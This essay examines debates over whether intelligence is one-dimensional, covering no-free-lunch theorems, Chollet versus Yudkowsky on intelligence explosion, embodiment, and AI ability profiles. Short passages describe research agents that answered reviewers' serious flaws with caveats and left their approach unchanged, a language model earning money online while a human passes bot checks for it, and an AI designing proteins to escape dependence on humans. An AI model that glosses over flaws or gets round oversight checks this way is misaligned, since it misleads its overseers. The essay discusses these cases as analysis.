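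But strict dominance is too strong a requirement even for humans and chimpanzees, the example its defenders like best. Alexander concedes that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, and does not insist that AI will be smarter than humans in every way. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025), from the newsletter AGI Friday, first proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when nobody can find anything at which the AI is less capable than a human. It then admits that an adult human would fail this test against a chimpanzee, and compares their power instead. It argues that humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon, and that at some point the chimpanzee's remaining advantages stop mattering.

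The essay also quotes a parody paper about "supersized machines", which argues that no machine can ever be larger than a human because height, weight and volume are different measures of size. The joke works because a cargo ship is larger than a human by all three measures. That doesn't settle whether a long, thin pole is larger than a person, since the pole can be taller but weigh less.

The remaining claim is about the abilities that decide who controls the future. Controlling the future is a purpose, like the airline's, so it can justify giving some abilities more weight than others. But unlike a claim of strict dominance, this one requires someone to say which abilities those are and show that a machine's remaining weaknesses are unimportant. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped develop the AGI Friday argument, is not convinced that they will be. He expects AI systems to learn to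 work around what they do badly, much as people turn on the lights before entering a dark room. But he expects a system that attempts something very big to run into tasks at which it is very bad. He thinks this leaves a risk of catastrophe, but makes a catastrophe likely to look weirder than people imagine.

Dominance also can't measure rates of growth, because one system either dominates another or doesn't. Scott Alexander accordingly argues only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that it will happen. He imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone strong enough to open it gets stronger still, which is a "strength explosion" without any single measure of strength. Similarly, an AI that became better than people at designing chips could lead to larger and faster AIs. Estimating how fast this would happen requires measuring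 particular abilities, such as chip design.

The lack of a single scale is just as much a problem for people who predict slow growth. Kelly writes that there is no evidence of intelligence growing exponentially by any measure, and that only the resources are growing that way. He asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a well-known forecaster of superhuman AI, for such evidence. Kurzweil replied that each additional level in a hierarchy of abilities takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels rise linearly. Kelly takes this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But levels only give an order, and the step from one to the next may be small or enormous. If there is no single measure of intelligence, as Kelly holds, then there is no overall rate of growth to call slow. Each ability could still scale sublinearly, but researchers would have to show this one ability at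 a time.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics go further and deny that general intelligence exists. They often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, results from the 1990s about search and learning.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for search in 1997. It concerns functions that assign a value from a finite set to each of a finite number of points. A search algorithm picks points one at a time, sees the value of each and never picks the same point twice. If every possible function is equally likely, all algorithms have the same probability of observing any given sequence of m values in m steps, as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the result. All algorithms therefore perform equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the observed values, such as the lowest value found. They tie because each new value is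 equally likely to be any of the possible values, regardless of those already seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a bowl of oatmeal to illustrate the version for learning. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The table compares two rules that both predict T on the first day. After that, one predicts the same result as the day before and the other predicts the opposite.

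| History | Mistakes when copying the previous day | Mistakes when predicting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 rules makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If the histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, the same as guessing.

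This result depends on the assumption that all histories are equally likely. If they are, two tasty breakfasts are no evidence about the third, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the assumption amounts to stating that learning is impossible. Wolpert does not recommend the assumption, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) he calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving other results. He also warns against dismissing the theorems too quickly. Showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not establish which algorithm to use, because performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems it is used on.

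*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a later, sharper theorem about when the tie occurs. If every function in a finite set is equally likely, all algorithms tie on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among its points always gives a function in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to have this property. For example, neighbouring points on a map of a mountain range have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern.

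Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids the tie by giving simple environments more weight. Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter defend that preference in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), where they call it absurd to assume that random data is as likely as structured data in any real situation.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

The theorem came up in a public quarrel in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which we play badly because we don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal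 intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Hassabis granted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also used the chess example to support his own position, writing that it is amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

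LeCun and three colleagues replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play far better. Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which the four researchers don't take for granted, limited memory, time and attention let people solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

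Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument about Turing machines. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it has no general intelligence without the right program. Kelly made a related objection in 2017, that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. Hassabis's examples from history are harder to answer. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to do, but people did not evolve to design airliners. If that range nevertheless includes designing airliners, it is wide enough to be called "general" in ordinary speech.

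Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a word means. LeCun denies that humans can do everything, which Hassabis never claimed. They do disagree about today's machines. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, while LeCun suggested that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training.

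### Coin flips and broad competence

The AI researcher François Chollet had also used the no-free-lunch theorem against the idea of general intelligence, in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered with an example about coins in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

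Suppose a coin may be biased, and a predictor must give the probability of heads on each flip. Laplace's rule of succession starts from the assumption that the coin's true frequency of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After M heads and N tails, it gives

probability of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the answer is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 0.67. After a thousand heads in a row it is about 0.999.

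By contrast, a predictor that treats every sequence of flips as equally likely, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, never learns anything. It assigns the same probability to a thousand heads followed by a tail as to a thousand and one heads, so after a thousand heads it still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next flip.

Yudkowsky then orders some predictors from less to more general. The first always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does almost as well on the same coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a bias of 0.07 or any other value. But it misses patterns. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it keeps giving heads a probability of about 1/2, while a person soon sees what comes next. Solomonoff induction, the incomputable method behind AIXI, is more general than the person because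 it can learn any sequence that a short program generates.

A general method does predict a little less accurately than one designed for the specific case. On a fair coin, Laplace's rule quickly settles near 1/2 and does almost as well as a predictor set to 1/2 from the start. All of these methods would fail in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, and so would people, but Yudkowsky's point is that we don't live in one. People could work on the Moon, although their ancestors didn't evolve there, because learning from experience still works there.

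When tasks have structure in common, a system doesn't have to learn it separately for each one. Laplace's rule, for example, handles infinitely many possible biases with one short formula. This answers an argument that Goldfeder and colleagues add to the theorem. They write that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero, but this assumes that every task needs its own share.

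Yudkowsky's ordering does not bring back a single scale. The fixed predictor still does slightly better than Laplace's rule on coins with a bias of 0.73, so neither dominates the other. Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal, and it holds only relative to the environments that the real world tends to produce. Someone who cared only about coins with that bias could reasonably reverse it.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

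Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks, not by a checklist of things it can already do.

They expect specialists to get there first. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded through design and training aimed at that one problem. Training one network on many tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but it can hurt when they compete for its capacity. They conclude that the AI that predicts protein shapes should not also be the one that folds laundry. Kelly expected the same trade-off and argued that no do-everything mind could match specialised ones.

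Both may be right that the best specialist usually beats the best generalist of the same period. But later generalists could still surpass people, whose abilities stay fixed. In the same way, a phone takes worse pictures than the best dedicated camera of its year, but much better ones than the digital cameras of the 1990s. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match specialists by routing each task to a specialised part of itself; such a system would look general from the outside.

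Learning speed has the clear advantage of giving a ratio scale for a single task. A system that learns to drive in 10 hours is twice as fast as one that needs 20, and one could test whether doubling the computing power halves the time. Comparisons across tasks still need weights. If one system learns chemistry in 10 hours and Finnish in 40, and another needs 20 hours for each, which one is the faster learner depends on how much each subject matters. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with "utility" but leave others to define that term, so they have not yet supplied the weights.

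Their proposal is also closer to the idea of superintelligence than its emphasis on specialisation suggests. Designing AI systems is a task humans can do, so a system that met the definition could learn to do it better than any human, which is the ability Good's feedback loop requires.

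## The argument that intelligence depends on body, environment and culture

Goldfeder and colleagues measure intelligence by how fast a system learns. In his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet focused more on what it has to learn from. He argued that intelligence is situational, meaning a mind is intelligent only in relation to its body, its environment, its culture and the problems it faces. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not make the rest of the line work faster. If he is right, a machine that redesigns its own software will soon gain little from doing so, and Good's feedback loop will stall.

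Apart from the no-free-lunch theorem, Chollet argues mostly from examples in biology and history. Yudkowsky answered them almost line by line in his reply for MIRI.

### A human brain in an octopus body

Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that it would learn to use its eight legs or survive for more than a few days. A human brain comes with built-in expectations of hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes that can follow an object while the head moves. Chollet says the brain needs these expectations to begin taking control of a human body. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

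Yudkowsky replies that a built-in expectation may or may not be open to correction. In terms of his coin example, the part of the brain that controls movement could resemble the predictor fixed at 0.73, or it could resemble Laplace's rule applied as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up. The second predictor also starts at 0.73, but it adjusts its estimate after each new flip.

Suppose the coin's true probability of heads is 0.07. After a thousand typical flips, the estimate of the learner with the head start will have fallen to about 0.13, and after ten thousand to just under 0.08. Laplace's rule without the head start would give about 0.07 after a thousand. A wrong expectation can therefore greatly increase the experience a learner needs, but it doesn't make learning impossible.

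Yudkowsky also doubts that the example matters much. He argues that people steering an octopus-like robot from a console could use their whole intelligence, as they do when they drive cars and fly aeroplanes, or could train a program to move the arms. He asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus body.

The octopus example is good evidence that human brains are fitted to human bodies. But natural selection never favored brains that could cope with a body picked at random, so we can't infer from the example whether an engineer could build a mind that copes with many bodies.

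### Feral children and inherited culture

Chollet's next example is children who grow up in the wild. He says they develop no human intelligence and can no longer acquire language when they return to society, though he grants that the evidence is scarce.

Yudkowsky compares the case of feral children with eyesight. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop well in a child who never sees, but that doesn't mean all its structure comes from the environment. Almost every child in our evolutionary past had both light and other people, so human brains didn't evolve to develop without them. Feral children therefore show what human brains have come to rely on, but not how much information culture supplies or whether a designer could supply it in some other way.

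He gives Go as an example of another way. Human masters learn from a long record of games and from stronger players. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from a database of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with none, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between learning Go this way and learning to reason or do science.

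Go differs from fields such as medicine in at least one important way. Its rules are complete and a program can always tell who won, so the program can easily get correct feedback by playing against itself. An AI that practised medicine without real patients would not get this feedback, because it could not observe whether they recovered.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, develops the point about culture by drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that the unit of adaptive human intelligence is a "collective brain" that passes knowledge down the generations. Bakshi counts cultural transmission among 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on one constraint does not carry over to the others. On this view, scaling up computing power alone cannot produce general intelligence.

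Unlike a feral child, a language model starts with more written culture than any person could read in a lifetime, because its developers train it on billions of human documents. But it lacks the part of culture that people pass on by showing each other how to do things. Bakshi also acknowledges that humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study, which makes it hard to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have.

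### How much experience is enough

Chollet concludes from the octopus and the children that intelligence can grow only if a mind, its senses and its environment develop together. Yudkowsky accepts that a learner needs some experience to get from broad expectations to a particular problem. But he rejects the unstated inference that the learner therefore needs a lot of experience, or so much that progress becomes slow.

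How long learning takes depends on the number of trials, the length of each and whether they can run at the same time. Suppose a task takes 10,000 trials to learn.

| Setting | Time per trial | Trials at once | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated game | 1 second | 1 | under 3 hours |
| Laboratory with one bench | 1 day | 1 | about 27 years |
| Laboratory with 1,000 benches | 1 day | 1,000 | 10 days |

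Faster processors would shorten the first case and do little for the other two. If planning each trial requires the result of the one before, the work takes 27 years, even with a thousand benches. A better learner could still save time by needing fewer trials.

Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky gives such figures for the tasks that matter to an intelligence explosion. Without them, the dependence on experience leaves open how long the learning would take, though Chollet treats it as settling the question. Economists have since built formal models of research in which slow experiments limit progress even when thinking is fast.

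### Clever people and power

Chollet argues that if the brain mattered most, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, but in practice they don't. He also imagines a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. He concludes that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence.

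The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky answers that even these three were very much like everybody else. None of them had a brain 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster.

Human geniuses could not have had a complex new mental ability that other people lack. Suppose such an ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species. So human geniuses are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to whether humans could reach the Moon.

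This is a strong reply to the inference from geniuses to machines, but it doesn't settle how much power a better mind would bring. Chollet claims that exceptional intelligence does not bring *proportionally* exceptional power. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence against this claim, because the two species differ in accumulated culture as well as in brains. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and tools.

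Still, only one of the two species accumulated those tools. A better brain evidently mattered a lot for starting the process, even if it explains little of the difference between centuries.

### Intelligence stored in civilisation

Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He describes brains as modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts.

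Chollet uses this idea to argue against the feedback loop. He claims that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than a human, though civilisation as a whole may do so over a long time and with billions of contributors. A superhuman AI would also be one individual, so he concludes that it could not build an AI more intelligent than itself.

Yudkowsky says Chollet's argument needs the very strong premise that when civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. He says Deep Blue disproved this for chess and AlphaGo Zero disproved it for Go, so Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is an exception. Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. In his view, people don't combine their thinking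 very efficiently because they can only exchange ideas through slow, narrow channels such as speech.

Chess is hard to divide among many people because each turn calls for one good move. Research is easier to divide, and thousands of scientists together achieve things that none of them could achieve alone. Chollet could also point out that AlphaGo Zero and the chips it ran on were products of civilisation.

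But a new AI would have access to all of this. It could read the same papers as a human researcher and use the same computers, and its developers could run thousands of copies. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little practical difference whether we call the result one agent or a hundred. Chollet's argument works only if the AI is a lone individual, or if it can't use some essential part of civilisation, most plausibly a part that requires hands, laboratories or people's cooperation.

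### Bottlenecks and linear progress

In the last part of the essay, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are already common and never explode. Better manufacturing robots can build even better ones, larger empires can conquer more land, and richer investors have more to invest. But he says that as one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks and opponents react, so progress is linear or follows an S-shaped curve that levels off.

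Science is his main example. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, and that mathematics in 2017 was advancing not much faster than in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers spend longer in training and work in narrower fields. He expects a similar problem inside a single mind, because the smarter a brain's parts are, the harder they would be to coordinate.

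Yudkowsky replies that world GDP has grown exponentially. When one input runs short, people often find a way around it, which is why the economy did not stop growing for lack of wheat in 1200. He broadly agrees that scientific progress has been roughly linear recently, but he blames human institutions and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch. A machine could copy another machine's knowledge. He also asks why the argument about coordination wouldn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees.

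GDP growth is enough to refute Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. But GDP doesn't measure intelligence, and an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early stages. Chollet's own evidence, that physics made "about as much progress" in the second half of the century as in the first, is more relevant to intelligence but rests on a judgement of importance, which has no agreed unit. If we accept that judgement, it suggests sublinear scaling, because the world had far more physicists in the second half.

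Yudkowsky accepts sublinear returns too. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, with no new physical experiments, progress might speed up only 50-fold, and that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most 5-fold. On average over that range, these guesses imply an elasticity of about 0.57 for thinking speed and no more than 0.23 for processor speed. But a 50-fold speed-up would still fit a year of research into about a week, so bottlenecks of this size would allow very rapid progress, at least until some further limit is reached.

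### The brain in a vat

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes a narrower version of the argument. In 2012 he argued that a brain in a vat cannot break out, because thinking alone does not supply knowledge of the outside world. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies this to AI systems that rewrite their own code. He accepts that they can make their software more efficient, which has the same effect as faster chips. But he argues that modifying itself cannot give a system a much broader understanding of the world than its stored data allow. He says people can correct mistakes and gain insight by reflecting on what they know, but the returns diminish unless they test their ideas in the world.

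Heylighen writes that computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess. But most human decisions concern people, markets, ecosystems and other systems whose future is uncertain, and for these he expects extra reasoning to bring diminishing returns. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no one has the data to predict which person will commit which crime and when.

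He also expects further training on existing human knowledge to add less and less. The recent jump in AI came from absorbing what people had learned about the world over thousands of years, and AI systems have now absorbed most of it. Learning something new will take instruments, robots and people who interact with the world.

Heylighen also argues that real problems have too many possibilities to search. A chess game with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns allows roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be written in 10^2000 ways. Any mind must therefore ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant. Animals get their sense of what is relevant from having bodies that must stay alive.

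These numbers rule out exhaustive search, but chess programs beat every human player without it. Heylighen himself says that language models learned a working sense of relevance from human writing. So a machine that learns from that writing doesn't need a body, even if people needed bodies to produce it.

His point about the vat is sound for a completely sealed system. Even then, a better mind may find more in the same data. AlphaFold, for instance, learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Besides, AI developers connect their systems to the internet, to users and to instruments, so the practical limit is how quickly and cheaply new data arrive.

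### Irreducible uncertainty

More data will not always help, because some mistakes come from randomness in the phenomenon itself and nobody can avoid them. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "irreducible error". They think AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess at relatively few real-world tasks, and that people are already close to the limit in many others. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

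AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives two reasons why a task may leave little room to outperform people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Chaotic systems provide examples of such hard tasks, because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially.

This limit can be severe. Suppose errors in a forecast double every day, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold. The forecast is then useful for about ten days. Measurements twice as precise would add one day, and measurements a thousand times as precise would add about ten.

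| Precision of measurement | Days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 32 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 20 |

This is sublinear scaling, and days of warning form a ratio scale. A better reasoner with the same measurements can't remove the limit, because weak reasoning doesn't cause it. This example doesn't show how many tasks have such a limit, and AI Impacts says that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room for better-than-human performance.

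Forecasting world events is a good test because people score the forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander rates forecasters on a rough scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. Professional human forecasters score about 35, the best AI forecaster about 30, and the best human team 40 to 50. By these figures, the prediction about forecasting still held when he wrote. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless lists both predictions among those that have been proven false or soon will be.

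Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent. To estimate how far, he uses past advances in forecasting and the gap between people and computers at chess, which give scores of 56, 65 and 85 for the best possible AI. He estimates that if skilled traders gave an event a 50 per cent chance and it happened, AIs with these scores would, on average, have given it 54, 56 and 62 per cent.

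He stresses that these estimates are rough, but they suggest that both sides could be partly right. The best possible forecaster may score well above the best humans and still be unable to remove most of the uncertainty. But a modest edge can be worth a lot. For example, a trader who wins 54 of every 100 even bets comes out eight stakes ahead.

The estimates also give a reason to doubt that people are near the limit in every field. Sport is unusually hard to forecast because leagues try to match their teams evenly. An older study found that prediction markets for sport did only slightly better than simple statistical models, which suggested that little remained to be predicted. Professionals on Metaculus, a forecasting site where most questions concern geopolitics, improve on coin-flip guesses by about three times as much as those markets did. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a separate estimate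 of the limit in each field to show that people have nearly reached it.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence depends on an environment but doesn't require a body. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan, not Kapoor's co-author.) Grounding gives a symbol its meaning by tying it consistently to something outside the system of symbols. They define embodiment as physical presence in space. A body provides grounding, but they argue that other things can provide it too.

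They treat intelligence as the possession of four properties and look at what each one needs:

- **Motivation** needs some outside standard that makes one state better than another.
- **Prediction** needs no grounding at all, since language models learn to predict text from text alone.
- **Understanding causes** needs a chance to act and observe the result, but the setting can be digital as long as its rules are consistent.
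- **Learning from experience** needs a way to value results and improve on them, which programs have already done in chess and Go.

Three of the four properties need grounding and none needs a body, so they conclude that intelligence doesn't need one either.

The main illustration is a language model that tries to earn money on the internet. It looks for work, writes and sells small programs, and finds out which activities pay best. A cooperative human transfers money and passes checks designed to keep out bots, but contributes no ideas. The example shows that a system can direct a complex project without a body of its own, but the project would fail without the human's body, bank account and legal identity.

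Ma and Narayanan still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. A system could learn from video that objects fall, but they call this extremely inefficient compared with having a body. They also accept that physical experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. Their argument is therefore about what is possible in principle and, like Chollet's, leaves open how much experience is needed and how long it would take to get.

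### Proofs, proteins and AI research in 2026

Events in November 2026 bear on both positions. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that computing the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers, by additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

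The systems that found the proofs had no bodies and ran no physical experiments. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean is a good example of the kind of digital environment that Ma and Narayanan describe, because its rules are consistent and it reliably rejects false steps. So, at least in mathematics, a machine without a body can outdo people on a very hard problem.

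The systems still depended on culture, because they had learned from centuries of human mathematics. The result also fits Heylighen's view, since he had listed theorem proving among the problems where computing power helps most.

Protein design is a harder test, because logic alone cannot show whether a design works. Yudkowsky suggested in 2017 that an AI able to design proteins to order could build its own biological machinery and would depend little on the human economy. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with some help from specialised programs. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, November 2026).

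Only laboratory tests could show which designs belonged to that 11 per cent, so the AI needed the physical world, though not a body of its own. The amount of testing was modest. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, testing 20 of them would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. If the success rate doubled, about nine tests would give the same chance. Better design can therefore replace some laboratory work but not all of it, and binding to a target is only an early step towards a useful medicine.

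The most direct test of Chollet's argument is whether AI can do AI research. On tasks with an automatic score, it already can. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which AI agents beat human experts, including training small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. None of these systems has yet built an AI more intelligent than itself without human help, which is what Chollet said could not happen, but they are doing substantial work on improving AI.

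Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also handle questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given data that doesn't fit its assumptions. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

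The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal could work. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

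Heylighen cites this experiment as early evidence that AI does worse on open-ended questions, and it supports that claim. It is weaker evidence that AI does worse because it lacks contact with the physical world, since both questions were about software and the agents could run whatever digital experiments they liked. Each agent also left more than half of its model budget unspent. Chollet's diagnosis that the environment is the bottleneck doesn't fit this case, because the agents had ample resources and judged badly how to use them.

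The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models. They also say that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is raising a measurable score. If most of it is raising scores, agents could do much of the work of building their successors despite these weaknesses. If not, poor judgement about which ideas to pursue would slow this process until the models improved.

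## Ability profiles: measuring many dimensions separately

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and bad at judging which ideas to pursue. A single score would have combined these abilities, whereas an ability profile scores each one separately. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed method so far for building such a profile.

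### Rating the questions

An ordinary test score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on how able the system is. For example, one small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, but 13.3 per cent on a harder one, OlymMATH Hard. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by rating the questions before they test any model.

They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they take no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth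 rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and named the collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The model made about 290,000 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to make 50, so making them all by hand would have taken at least 2,900 hours.

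To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each rubric, with three people rating each question. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 counts as good. After they discussed their larger disagreements, GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. The raters also co-wrote the study, so outsiders might read the rubrics differently. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, but the results don't depend on using GPT-4o as the rater, since DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the people almost as well and gave similarly good predictions.

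### From answers to a profile

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each ability, they calculated how often a model succeeded at each level of demand. They counted only the questions on which no other demand was higher, because a wrong answer to a question that demands level 3 in logic and level 5 in chemistry reveals little about logic. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

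Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, answered 62 per cent of the natural science questions correctly and has an ability of 4.3 in that field. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its percentage would have fallen below 40, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas an IQ score compares a person with a population.

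Suppose a question demands level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 2 in knowledge. Model A has abilities of 5 and 3, and Model B has abilities of 3 and 5, so both average 4. To calculate each model's chance of answering correctly, assume that a model has even odds of meeting a demand when its ability equals that demand, and that each extra level of ability multiplies the odds by five. Assume also that the model must meet both demands and that the two chances are independent.

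| Model | Quantitative ability | Knowledge ability | Chance of meeting the quantitative demand | Chance of meeting the knowledge demand | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 83% | 83% | 69% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 17% | 99% | 17% |

Model A is about four times as likely to succeed, although the averages are equal. Swapping the two demands would reverse the result.

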